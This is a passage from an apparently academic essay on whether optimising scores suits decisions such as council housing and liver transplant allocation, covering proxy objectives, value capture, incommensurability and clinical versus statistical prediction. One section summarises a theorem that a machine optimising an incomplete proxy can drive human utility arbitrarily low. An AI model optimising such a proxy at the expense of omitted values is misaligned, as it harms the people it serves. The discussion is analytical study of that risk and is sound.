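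Seven patient charities made this complaint in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), citing modelling based on the Edinburgh transplant unit's records. In that modelling, patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the standard measures. The score predicted that the typical older patient would survive 263 days without a transplant and the typical younger patient 861. With a transplant, the predictions were almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, not far below the ceiling of about 1,826. The median benefit was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger.

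Some of that difference may be real, since an older person with a failing liver may well die sooner without a transplant, and biases in the waiting-list data may explain some more. But it is hard to believe that a new liver gives a 35-year-old no more extra life than a 65-year-old, and the nearly equal survival after transplant must be due in large part to the cutoff for counting survival.

The five-year limit is a case of mismeasurement. The score also has an omitted payoff, which is quality of life. Constant itching or exhaustion does not affect the score unless it shortens the patient's life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, told the charities, "I wasn't living; I was existing."

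The scheme has changed since, though slowly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that officials updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and a full review followed. *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, lists several of the review's recommendations as of September 2025. The review recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life in any score based on need, and give patients an appeal. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the modelling that the charities had cited.

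### A theorem about incomplete objectives

How bad can it get if an objective leaves something out? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions there is no limit. In their model a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and gives a machine a proxy objective that mentions only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. They assume the following:

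- The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up more of the budget.
- Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute that it mentions, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.

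The theorem also requires that, for every number $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you change the state far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or worse than $u$. Then for any $u$, however low, and any attribute the proxy omits, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

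The proof starts with the feasible states that have utility of at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits, which leaves the proxy score unchanged, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least $u$, so its utility must be less than $u$.

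Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest of all. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the site starts with high diversity and well-being, the numbers might run like this:

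| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first, so a check partway through would show an improvement. The proxy then keeps rising while utility falls below its starting level. This loss is limited when the floors are set at zero, and the unlimited losses in the theorem require much lower floors.

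There are several ways to avoid this result. One is for the compactness condition to fail, which happens if trading one attribute for another never starts to lower utility. For example, if utility is $s_1 + s_2$ and the budget is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$, the machine can keep trading one attribute for the other forever and utility stays at 10. Given some technical conditions, compactness does hold if the extra utility from spending more of the budget on any one attribute shrinks towards zero, as seems true of most things people want.

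Even with compactness, losses can be avoided if the machine has to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its present level. A proxy that matches the person's utility at those levels then rises only when utility does. This is hard to do when nobody has a full list of the omitted attributes.

The person can also revise the objective as things change. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly between revisions, and if each new proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. If the machine may waste resources, the person cannot guarantee a gain, but can rule out a loss by switching it off immediately. Revising the objective while holding omitted attributes constant leads to the best feasible state if we also assume that utility is concave and the constraint convex.

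A council that lets one flat at a time is very different from the machine in this model. It can choose Colin over Irene, but it can't make anyone lonelier without limit in exchange for fewer admissions. It would be more like the machine if managers spent ten years cutting the visits that keep tenants company and using the money to hire nurses, because admissions were all that anybody reported. So the theorem is better evidence against optimising an incomplete objective for years than against using one to make a single choice.

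### Seven objections to predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to predictive optimisation, which means making decisions about people by predicting their futures, and test these objections on eight systems. One of the systems is Impact Pro, and the other seven systems appear below.

- *Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.* EAB Navigate predicts which students will drop out. A student might be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't stop her.
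- *The target differs from what people care about.* The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps to decide which families a Pennsylvania county investigates, should find children at risk of mistreatment. It predicts further referrals and placement in foster care.
- *The training data don't match the people being judged.* The lender Upstart knows who repaid only among people who got a loan in the first place.
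- *Social outcomes are hard to predict.* COMPAS, which courts use to assess defendants, had access to 137 features, and a simple model with two did nearly as well.
- *Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully fix this.* The life insurance tool Velogica uses criminal history, which is correlated with race.
- *People can't effectively contest the result.* Facebook's suicide prediction can send police to a user's home, and users have no way to find out why or to opt out.
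- *People adapt to the measure, which makes it less informative.* This is Goodhart's law. Job applicants who expect software like HireVue's to assess them often use fancier words.

Wang and colleagues claim that these flaws are inherent, and that developers can't avoid them without losing what made the method attractive. They looked for evidence that each of seven objections applies to each of eight systems, and report some for all 56 pairings. The evidence is concrete for 22 pairings and partial or circumstantial for the other 34. They attribute the weaker evidence mostly to companies disclosing little and to a lack of published research. They chose the eight systems from a list of 47 for their importance, so the results don't show how a typical system would do. They conclude only that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", and that developers should therefore have to justify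 each use, which would be easy for a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday.

How far this supports premise 2 depends on what "inherent" means. Wang and colleagues suggest remedies that include methods for estimating what an intervention causes, and simpler models that people can understand and challenge. They point out that each such change moves a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimisation. Their criticism of the products on sale is fair. But a council could run a trial to learn whom a flat helps most, then rank applicants by estimated benefit. It would still be optimising a quantified objective, and it would have answered the first objection. This would take several years and a lot of money, which is largely why vendors don't offer it.

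### When the measure replaces the value

In the cases so far, somebody still remembered the original goal and could complain. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how the goal can disappear from people's own thinking as well. Value capture happens when:

1. a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming;
2. their surroundings present a simplified version of those values, often as a number;
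3. the simplified version, exactly as they found it, comes to dominate their reasoning.

Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long-planned European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, though they had probably never decided that step counts mattered more than art or friendship. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder give a more systematic example in their study of the *US News* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, prospective students had to ask themselves what kind of legal education they wanted. Afterwards, most took it for granted that they wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit them. The schools changed too, but Nguyen treats them separately, because a dean who drops a programme for poor local students when donors follow the rankings may value it as much as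 ever and only be responding to incentives.

A council is most exposed to a form of value capture that Nguyen calls application capture, where people still describe their values as before but use the metric whenever they apply them. The caseworker would still say that she wants to house whoever needs it most, but if someone asked her who that was, she would read out the name at the top of the list. By then, adding a box to the form for departing carers would make little difference to how she thinks, because she no longer treats anything outside the score as a sign of need.

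But using a proxy doesn't have to end this way. You might follow a step count for a few months, then check whether your body feels any better and give up the count if it doesn't. Nguyen doesn't call this value capture, because you still judge the step count by your fuller idea of health. His evidence is about students, academics and governments, so someone would have to study caseworkers to find out whether they go the same way.

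### Auditing, replacing and arguing about targets

Defenders of optimisation can accept most of this and still argue that a bad target can be fixed. Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the problem with the health programme because its target was written down and they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. If a hundred nurses had chosen the patients instead, researchers could still have found a racial gap, but they would have struggled to identify what the nurses were aiming for. The computer scientist Rediet Abebe and colleagues, quoted in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, argue that computing requires "explicit choices about inputs, objectives, constraints, and assumptions", and that this can bring value judgements into the open. The housing authorities that ranked veterans first without saying why did not have to state their objectives or assumptions.

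This is a strong reply, but an objective can be explicit and still be hard for the people it affects to examine. In 2025, seven years after the scheme began, the liver charities complained that the weight of each variable in the score was unclear and asked for independent experts to check the calculation. Replacing a target can also be slow. According to PSC Support, adjustments that the scheme's own advisers had agreed had still not been made after more than five years.

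Missing considerations can't always be added to the target. Those running the liver review wanted to include quality of life but had no validated way to measure it for these patients. A designer can combine several measures in one target, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that such composites quickly become unwieldy and that people rarely debate them properly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies whether a proxy includes one attribute out of ten or nine. Their results support revising the proxy frequently more than they support adding attributes to it.

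Revision, though, depends on somebody noticing that the target doesn't match the goal. Academic researchers noticed in the American case, and patients and clinicians noticed in the British one. Staff who work with a score every day are more likely to confuse it with a patient's health than a patient who can't sleep for itching is, which is a good reason to give people outside the office a say in what the score measures.

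Some institutions can measure their goal directly. A lender that only wants its money back can predict repayment, so premise 2 isn't true of all optimisation. It does seem true wherever the goal is to meet need or improve health, because records don't measure either directly. The caseworker also has to infer need from signs, as the model does, and she can be wrong. Her advantage is that she can use different signs for different people, such as hospital admissions for Colin and a sister's plane ticket for Irene, whereas the council has to choose one target for everybody on the list.

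## Whether unlike considerations can be put on one scale

Premise 3 is that optimising forces the council to put things as different as hospital admissions, loneliness and the risk of violence on one scale. If some considerations have no common scale, better data and software won't create one. This premise therefore gives critics their best chance of showing that optimisation removes something as a matter of logic.

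Institutions routinely put unlike things on one scale. *A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) treats producing numbers as a social practice that takes work and provokes reactions. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) describes how the *US News* law school rankings applied one algorithm to all schools, including some with distinct missions such as public service. Their deans had plenty to say about what made the schools special, and it frustrated them to see it all "reduced to a single number".

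It is easy to write a formula that combines public service with exam scores, but philosophers dispute whether any such formula could get the comparisons right. Those who doubt it usually call the considerations "incommensurable". Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says that philosophers have used this word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Some of these ideas pose no problem for the council. For example, the word may mean only that you can rank two things but can't say by how much one is better, and a council with one flat needs only the ranking.

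Other uses express a refusal to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Raz thinks most people would be indignant because you can't have certain relationships at all unless you regard them as beyond comparison with money, not because companionship is worth more. That may be true of marriage, but the council isn't offering to buy anything from Irene or Colin. Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly that comparing the overall value of two goods is often pointless, as ranking every work of art would be. Ruth Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods anyway, and the council has to when it lets a flat.

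The meaning that threatens the council's scale is that neither of two things is better than the other, nor are they equally good.

### Ten minutes on a bus

Raz argued that this can happen by comparing two careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The argument works just as well for two people's claims to a flat. Suppose that Dawn's former partner has found her address twice and broken in once. Paul has kidney failure and sleeps in his car between dialysis sessions. Peter is in exactly Paul's situation, except that his bus to the clinic takes ten minutes longer. Chang calls the reasoning the small-improvement argument:

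1. Paul's claim is neither stronger nor weaker than Dawn's.
2. Peter's claim is slightly stronger than Paul's.
3. Peter's claim is not stronger than Dawn's.
4. Therefore Paul's claim is not stronger than Dawn's, not weaker and not equal.

If Paul's and Dawn's claims were equal, any claim stronger than Paul's would also be stronger than Dawn's, just as a gram added to one side of a level balance tips it. Peter's claim is stronger than Paul's, so it would also have to be stronger than Dawn's. But it is hard to believe that ten minutes on a bus determines whether a sick man or a woman in danger should get the flat.

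Peter's advantage over Paul is hard to dispute, because they differ in only one respect, which favours Peter. The premise that neither Paul nor Dawn has the stronger claim is less certain. A caseworker who can't tell which claim is stronger may wrongly conclude that neither is. Some philosophers think that all the supposed examples are like this. On their view, the right scale exists, but we don't know where the claims fall on it.

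If the argument succeeds, no score can be right about these three people, however precise it is. Given any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, but Dawn and Paul would not be equal and neither would rank above the other.

### On a par, or merely vague

Chang accepts the argument but thinks that Dawn's and Paul's claims are still comparable. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to a hack. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hack, so those two are comparable. One small step along the series surely can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation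 besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

The chain of sculptors looks suspiciously like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Luke Elson and other critics have raised this objection.

Suppose Chang is right. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two caseworkers could then disagree about Dawn and Paul without either making a mistake. Chang adds that someone facing options on a par can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. This is attractive for a person choosing a career, but much less so for an official choosing between strangers, since Paul could fairly ask why the caseworker's commitment to Dawn should count against him.

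John Broome and others think that the comparison is only vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle it. "Has a stronger claim than" may have borderline cases too, in which case it is neither true nor false that Paul's claim is stronger than Dawn's. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the argument can't distinguish this vagueness from real incomparability. Broome also tried to prove that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but his proof relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. A simpler reason to accept the vagueness view is that everybody already agrees that words are vague, whereas a fourth relation isn't needed for anything else.

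The council probably doesn't need to settle this dispute, because somebody there has to choose the scoring formula either way. If the comparison between Dawn and Paul is vague, a formula makes it precise in one of several acceptable ways, much as a voting age does for adulthood. If they are on a par or incomparable, the formula imposes an order where there was none. In both cases, the facts about Dawn and Paul don't determine which formula to use.

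Deciding such cases one at a time can produce inconsistencies that a score avoids. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is merely not worse than any other. When nobody's claim is at least as strong as everyone else's, the council can meet only Sen's weaker standard. Suppose that on Monday a caseworker gives a flat to Dawn rather than Peter, and on Tuesday a colleague gives one to Paul rather than to a woman in exactly Dawn's position. Each decision is defensible, but Paul now has a flat and Peter, whose claim was stronger than Paul's, does not. Philosophers discuss the same pattern in a person who keeps switching careers and ends up worse off. Broome's answer is that she isn't irrational if she disowns her earlier choice, but that doesn't help Peter. A formula might have ranked Dawn arbitrarily, but it would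 have put Peter ahead of Paul on both days.

### When a number can represent a ranking

Mathematicians have worked out exactly which rankings a score can represent. Write $x \succeq y$ for "$x$'s claim is at least as strong as $y$'s". A score $u$ represents the ranking if, for every pair of applicants,

$$x \succeq y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) \ge u(y).$$

A single score can represent a ranking of a finite list of applicants if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive (Dean, 2015, *Choice, Preferences and Utility*). Complete means that for any two people, at least one has a claim as strong as the other's. Transitive means that if Irene's claim is at least as strong as Colin's, and Colin's is at least as strong as Maureen's, then Irene's is at least as strong as Maureen's. One way to build the score is to give each person one point for everybody on the list, themselves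 included, whose claim is no stronger than theirs.

The same two conditions are enough for an infinite set if it is countable, meaning that you can number its members first, second, third and so on. A ranking over an uncountable set, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1, must also have a countable set of benchmark cases such that whenever $x$ ranks strictly above $y$, some benchmark $z$ satisfies $x \succeq z \succeq y$.

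The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic example of a ranking that fails this condition. Suppose the council ranks by danger and uses waiting time only to break ties. Let danger $d$ and waiting time $w$ each be any real number from 0 to 1, and suppose some score $u(d, w)$ represents the ranking.

1. At each level of danger, the person who has waited longest outranks the newest arrival, so $u(d,1) > u(d,0)$.
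2. Between any two real numbers there is a fraction, so for each $d$ we can pick a fraction $q(d)$ between $u(d,0)$ and $u(d,1)$.
3. If $d'$ is greater than $d$, then everyone at $d'$ outranks everyone at $d$. So $u(d',0) > u(d,1)$, and therefore $q(d') > q(d)$.
4. Every level of danger thus gets a different fraction. But the fractions are countable and the levels of danger are not, so there aren't enough fractions to go round, and $u$ can't exist.

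Each level of danger needs its own stretch of the number line to hold all the waiting times, and the line has no room for that many separate stretches.

This looks like a gift to the critic, because a perfectly clear moral priority turns out to have no numerical scale. But the proof depends on measuring danger to infinitely many decimal places. If caseworkers grade danger in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and count waiting time in days, up to 9,999, then

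$$u = 10{,}000 \times \text{danger} + \text{days waited}$$

represents the ranking exactly. Someone at danger level 3 who applied today scores 30,000, which beats the 29,999 of someone at level 2 who has waited 27 years. The formula is even an ordinary weighted sum. The weight of 10,000 doesn't mean that anybody thinks one grade of danger is worth 10,000 days. It is just large enough that waiting time can never outweigh danger.

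The council could also do without the single number. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) describes lexicographic representations, which give each option a list of numbers. The council would compare options by the first number and use later numbers only to break ties, as when sorting a spreadsheet by one column and then another.

### Keeping more than one score

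Strict priority therefore isn't a serious obstacle, but incompleteness is, and Dawn's and Paul's claims seem to be an example of it. If neither claim is at least as strong as the other, no single score can represent the ranking, whether there are three applicants or infinitely many.

A set of scores can still represent the ranking, with $x \succeq y$ exactly when every score in the set gives $x$ at least as high a value as $y$. Suppose caseworkers rate danger at 8 for Dawn and 3 for both Paul and Peter. They rate illness at 2 for Dawn, 7 for Paul and 7.2 for Peter, whose longer journey makes his treatment slightly harder to bear. Suppose they also agree that danger should have between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight, but can't agree on a narrower range.

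| | Dawn | Paul | Peter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger 70%, illness 30% | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.26 |
| Danger 30%, illness 70% | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.94 |
| Danger 50%, illness 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Peter beats Paul whichever weights you use. Dawn beats both men on the first row and loses to both on the second, so the full set of scores doesn't rank her against either. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. But if the council compromises and uses only the bottom row, Dawn ties with Paul and loses to Peter. Ten minutes on a bus has then decided who gets the flat, and nobody could tell that from the scores of 5.1 and 5.0 alone.

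Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found the requirements for representing a ranking by a set of scores "surprisingly weak" unless the set has to be finite. With no restriction on the scores, every ranking that is reflexive (everyone's claim is at least as strong as itself) and transitive has such a set, a result that *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) credits to them. To prove it, for each applicant $z$, let the score $u_z$ give 1 to everyone whose claim is at least as strong as $z$'s and 0 to everyone else. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity $x$ gets a 1 wherever $y$ does. If not, then $u_y$ gives $x$ a 0 and $y$ a 1. So $x \succeq y$ exactly when every score gives $x$ at least as much as it gives $y$.

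For any finite list, a result in Dean's notes guarantees a single score that respects every comparison that has an answer, as the bottom row of the table does with Peter and Paul. But the score doesn't show which comparisons had an answer. When one applicant scores higher than another, the first may have the stronger claim, or the two claims may have been unranked until the formula put them in order. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) states that one function can't capture "all information" about an incomplete ranking.

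If some claims really are unranked, a single-number objective must lose something, but the council can avoid the loss by keeping several scores. Its software could remove everyone who does worse than some other applicant on every score, which here means Paul, and leave a caseworker to choose between Dawn and Peter. This works well for three people, but with a thousand applicants and a wide range of acceptable weights, the shortlist might contain hundreds of names, which would barely help the caseworker. Choosing the range is also a value judgement, because somebody had to decide that danger could have 70 per cent of the weight but not 90.

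### When context reverses a ranking

Critics separately object that the weights in the table apply to everyone in the same way. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, a paper about AI assistants, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) give a short proof that fixed weights can fail. The proof also applies to flats.

Suppose that the council scores each applicant on predicted risk and on nights without a home in the past year. Irene has 64 and 20, and Colin has 64 and 30. If Irene's sister is staying, Colin should come first. If she is leaving, Irene should. Neither the risk model nor the count of nights takes the sister into account, so both applicants keep the same scores either way. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the gap between them is

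$$(64w_1 + 30w_2) - (64w_1 + 20w_2) = 10w_2,$$

whether or not the sister has bought a ticket. If $w_2$ is positive, Colin comes first in both situations, and if it is negative, Irene does. No choice of weights puts Colin first in one situation and Irene first in the other.

The failure comes from premise 1, not from addition, since any formula gives the same answer for the same inputs. Zhou and colleagues agree that their result doesn't rule out a single score in principle. A score is adequate once it includes the variables that govern the context, and they think the hard part is deciding which variables those are.

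However, adding a variable is not always enough. Let $a$ be an applicant's number of admissions, and let $c$ be 1 if a carer is about to leave and 0 otherwise. Among people with no departing carer, three admissions suggest more need than one. Among people whose carer is leaving, one admission might suggest more need than three, because someone with only one may have been relying more heavily on the carer. A score of the form $w_1a + w_2c$ can't produce both rankings, because $w_1$ must be positive to rank three admissions above one when $c = 0$ and negative to rank one above three when $c = 1$.

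The solution is to let the weight depend on the context. For instance, the council could score people without a departing carer at $a$, and people with one at $5 - a$:

| | One admission | Three admissions |
|---|---|---|
| No carer leaving | 1 | 3 |
| Carer leaving | 4 | 2 |

Someone in Irene's position now comes top. The two rules fit into one fixed formula, $a + 5c - 2ac$, where the last term reverses the effect of admissions when a carer is leaving. Statisticians call this kind of term an interaction, and most machine learning models learn interactions automatically if the training data contain enough examples. A change of direction therefore doesn't by itself rule out using a formula, even if, as philosophers known as moral particularists think, any consideration can change direction between cases.

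The need for enough examples limits this solution. Twenty yes-or-no facts about people's circumstances can combine in 1,048,576 ways, far more than the number of past applicants to any council. A model has to extrapolate to most combinations from the few in its training data. A caseworker hasn't seen most of them either, but she can reason about what it would mean for someone who has just lost her sight if her carer left.

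Zhou and colleagues suggest treating a single score as a hypothesis to test. People first rank the options in a range of situations. The score passes if it usually ranks them in the same order as people did, rarely breaks a firm constraint, and does nearly as well in deliberately difficult conditions. A council could test a score this way by asking experienced caseworkers to rank some old applications from the full files, then comparing their rankings with the score's. This would show how often the score goes wrong, provided the caseworkers' rankings were themselves sound.

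### Redescribing judgement as maximising

Philosophers have a general technique, called *consequentialising*, for turning moral judgements into something to maximise. It comes from debates about consequentialism, the view that an act is right when no alternative would have a better outcome. Opponents object that this view would require a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. A consequentialist can answer that an outcome in which the judge violates the man's rights is very bad. Consequentialising a moral theory means doing this for all its verdicts, by finding a ranking of outcomes on which the best available outcome always comes from an act that the theory permits.

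The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes one recipe, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. The council could apply it by asking the caseworker what she would do in every possible case and ranking the outcomes of her choices highest. She would then be maximising something, even if she had never thought of it that way.

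The recipe doesn't always work. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that a theory's verdicts amount to maximising exactly one complete ranking if and only if they meet three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* With the same options, the same choices are right whoever is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas.* At least one option is always permissible.
- *Dominance.* If $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong when both are available, then $y$ is never right when $x$ is available.

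One policy that violates dominance lets the council house anyone whose need is at least 80 per cent of the greatest need on the list. Suppose Ann's need is 100 and Bill's is 80. If a third applicant's need is 120, the cut-off is 96, so the council may house Ann but not Bill. If that need is 60 instead, Ann's is the greatest, so the cut-off is 80 and the council may house either Ann or Bill. No fixed ranking of Ann and Bill produces both results.

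Agent neutrality, the requirement that the same ranking of outcomes apply to everyone, fails if a caseworker must not give a flat to her own brother but her colleague may. The obvious response is to let the ranking depend on who is choosing, or on who else is on the list. Brown objects that many different rankings would then fit the verdicts equally well, so there would be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. The objection matters to a philosopher defining consequentialism, but not to a council writing software, which needs only one ranking that works.

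Moral dilemmas are harder to represent on a single scale. If the council has an absolute duty to house both Dawn and Paul but has only one flat, it does wrong whichever of them it houses. Yet any ranking of a finite number of options has at least one option that no other outranks, and choosing that option counts as permissible. A ranking can therefore match the council's decision to house Dawn, but it can't represent the judgement that the council has wronged Paul.

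A ranking can be sensitive to context without breaking any of Brown's conditions. He treats the outcome of an act as the entire world that would result, so housing Colin while Irene's sister stays is a different outcome from housing him while she leaves, and the two can be ranked differently. Caseworkers' files are finite, so by the result in Dean's notes, a complete and transitive ranking of the cases they describe can be represented by a numerical score. Someone who accepts the caseworker's verdict about Irene therefore can't object that no quantity could yield it. Premise 3 fails as a claim about logic, except for what a single number can't show about unranked claims and dilemmas.

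Qualitative judgement can also remain part of the decision. The caseworker could judge how much Irene depends on her sister and rate it from 0 to 10. The formula could then use that rating as an input, much as a count of hides incorporated an assessor's knowledge of the land.

But proving that a score exists is not enough to calculate it. The recipe starts from the caseworker's verdicts, so a council would need her judgement on every case before it could calculate anything. Many philosophers also find the results gimmicky. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, W. D. Ross held that even if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong, so its badness can't explain why it is wrong. Similarly, a score that puts Irene first because the caseworker would have put her first doesn't explain why she should be first. Seth Lazar still consequentialises his own moral theory,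 though he doesn't believe the result, so that he can use the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. A council might use scores for much the same reason.

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats the question of whether we *should* redescribe a theory in this way as more important than whether we can. For the council, the answer depends largely on who fills in the value of $c$. The formula $a + 5c - 2ac$ gives the right order once somebody has entered a 1 for "carer about to leave". Suppose Irene's sister has bought a ticket but tells the caseworker she may not be able to go through with it. The council could decide in advance that a ticket counts as leaving, but somebody would still have to decide whether that includes a refundable ticket, or a sister who says she'll be back by Easter.

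## Judging decisions by their average result

Even if the council has chosen a target and a scale it can defend, it still has to pick a scoring rule. According to premise 4, it will pick the rule with the best average result over all applicants, and Irene is only one of thousands. Psychologists have argued about this way of judging since 1954, when Paul Meehl compared clinicians with formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

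### One boy and a class of boys

Gordon Allport refused to treat the reoffending rate for delinquents from broken homes as one boy's chance of reoffending. He argued that the boy is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that anyone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which, barring accidents.

However, nobody knows all the causes, and people who reject the table must still base their decisions on something. Austin Bradford Hill replied that doctors also rely on past patients, sometimes only two or three. In his view, a doctor who ignores the statistics is using a smaller set of statistics from memory.

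Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a dictator who makes you play Russian roulette and lets you choose between two revolvers. Each has six chambers, with one live round in the first revolver and five in the second. Although you will play only once and are unlike anyone else, you would still want the revolver with one round.

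They concede that it is hard to choose which class of people to take a person's rate from. Meehl was then 75, and an insurer could look up the death rate for white men of his age. His damaged heart valve would raise the figure, his daily five-mile walk would lower it, and his enlarged left ventricle would raise it again. Each figure is a correct rate for some class of men. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with enough cases to give a stable rate, but no sharp line separates stable rates from unstable ones.

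So Allport was partly right. Irene's 64 per cent is the rate among all people whose forms match hers, and there is another rate, which nobody has measured, among those whose sister is about to emigrate. The 64 per cent is still worth using if the form is all you have.

### Seventy years of comparisons

Meehl restricted his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The claim also applied only when the clinician and the formula used the same machine-readable data. Recht stresses that Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

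The data could include human judgement. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 items, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The researcher combined the ratings into a scale, using weights chosen by hand. The scale correctly forecast the result for about 81 per cent of 343 patients, compared with about 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff, who discussed each patient at a conference. The staff evidently noticed useful things about their patients but were bad at combining them into a forecast.

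The oldest comparison is Ernest Burgess's parole study of 1928. By Recht's account, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 of the 21 factors in their favour offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared this tally of factors with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, but accounts of the result differ. In the extracts from Meehl's book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the tally when they predicted success (85 and 80 per cent right, against 76) and much less accurate when they predicted failure (30 and 51 per cent, against 69). Recht gives the same figures for the psychiatrists but 86 and 51 per cent for the tally. Grove and Meehl report three psychiatrists instead of two, and 3,000 prisoners instead of the 1,000 in Meehl's book. In every version the tally did respectably,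 and it covered every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could leave doubtful cases undecided.

In most later studies the clinicians had more information than the formula used. For example, in 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin had counsellors at the University of Minnesota predict the marks of 162 first-year students. The counsellors had each student's test results, an eight-page form the student had filled in and an interview. A clerk put only the student's rank at school and an aptitude score into an equation. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated with actual marks at 0.69 and the clerk's at 0.70. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45.

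William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 such studies in a meta-analysis. They counted a study as favouring one side if the gap in accuracy was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. According to Grove and Meehl's summary, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and eight favoured the clinicians. In most studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less. Their experience made little or no difference. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl suspect that chance and the extra information explain those results. A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions. Recht reports that 52 per cent favoured statistical methods, 38 per cent were comparable and 10 per cent favoured clinical judgement.

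Formulas were rarely worse than human judgement in these studies, but in about half of the comparisons they weren't noticeably better either. Meehl was more careful in 1954 than his reputation suggests. Nearly all of his 16 to 20 studies concerned predictions of reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and he did not think they justified a sweeping generalisation. Later studies cover a much wider range of outcomes, including cancer recovery, business failures and football games.

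### How the metric picks the winner

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once both sides accept Meehl's conditions and agree to judge predictions by their average result. His proof starts with $N$ people. As before, $v_i$ is person $i$'s record, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Everyone agrees in advance on a penalty $L(p, y)$ for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$.

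1. People with the same record $v$ must get the same prediction, $p(v)$, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on.
2. Sort people into groups with identical records. Let $n_v$ be the number of people in a group, and let $q_v$ be the fraction of them for whom the outcome happens.
3. The average penalty is then a sum over groups:

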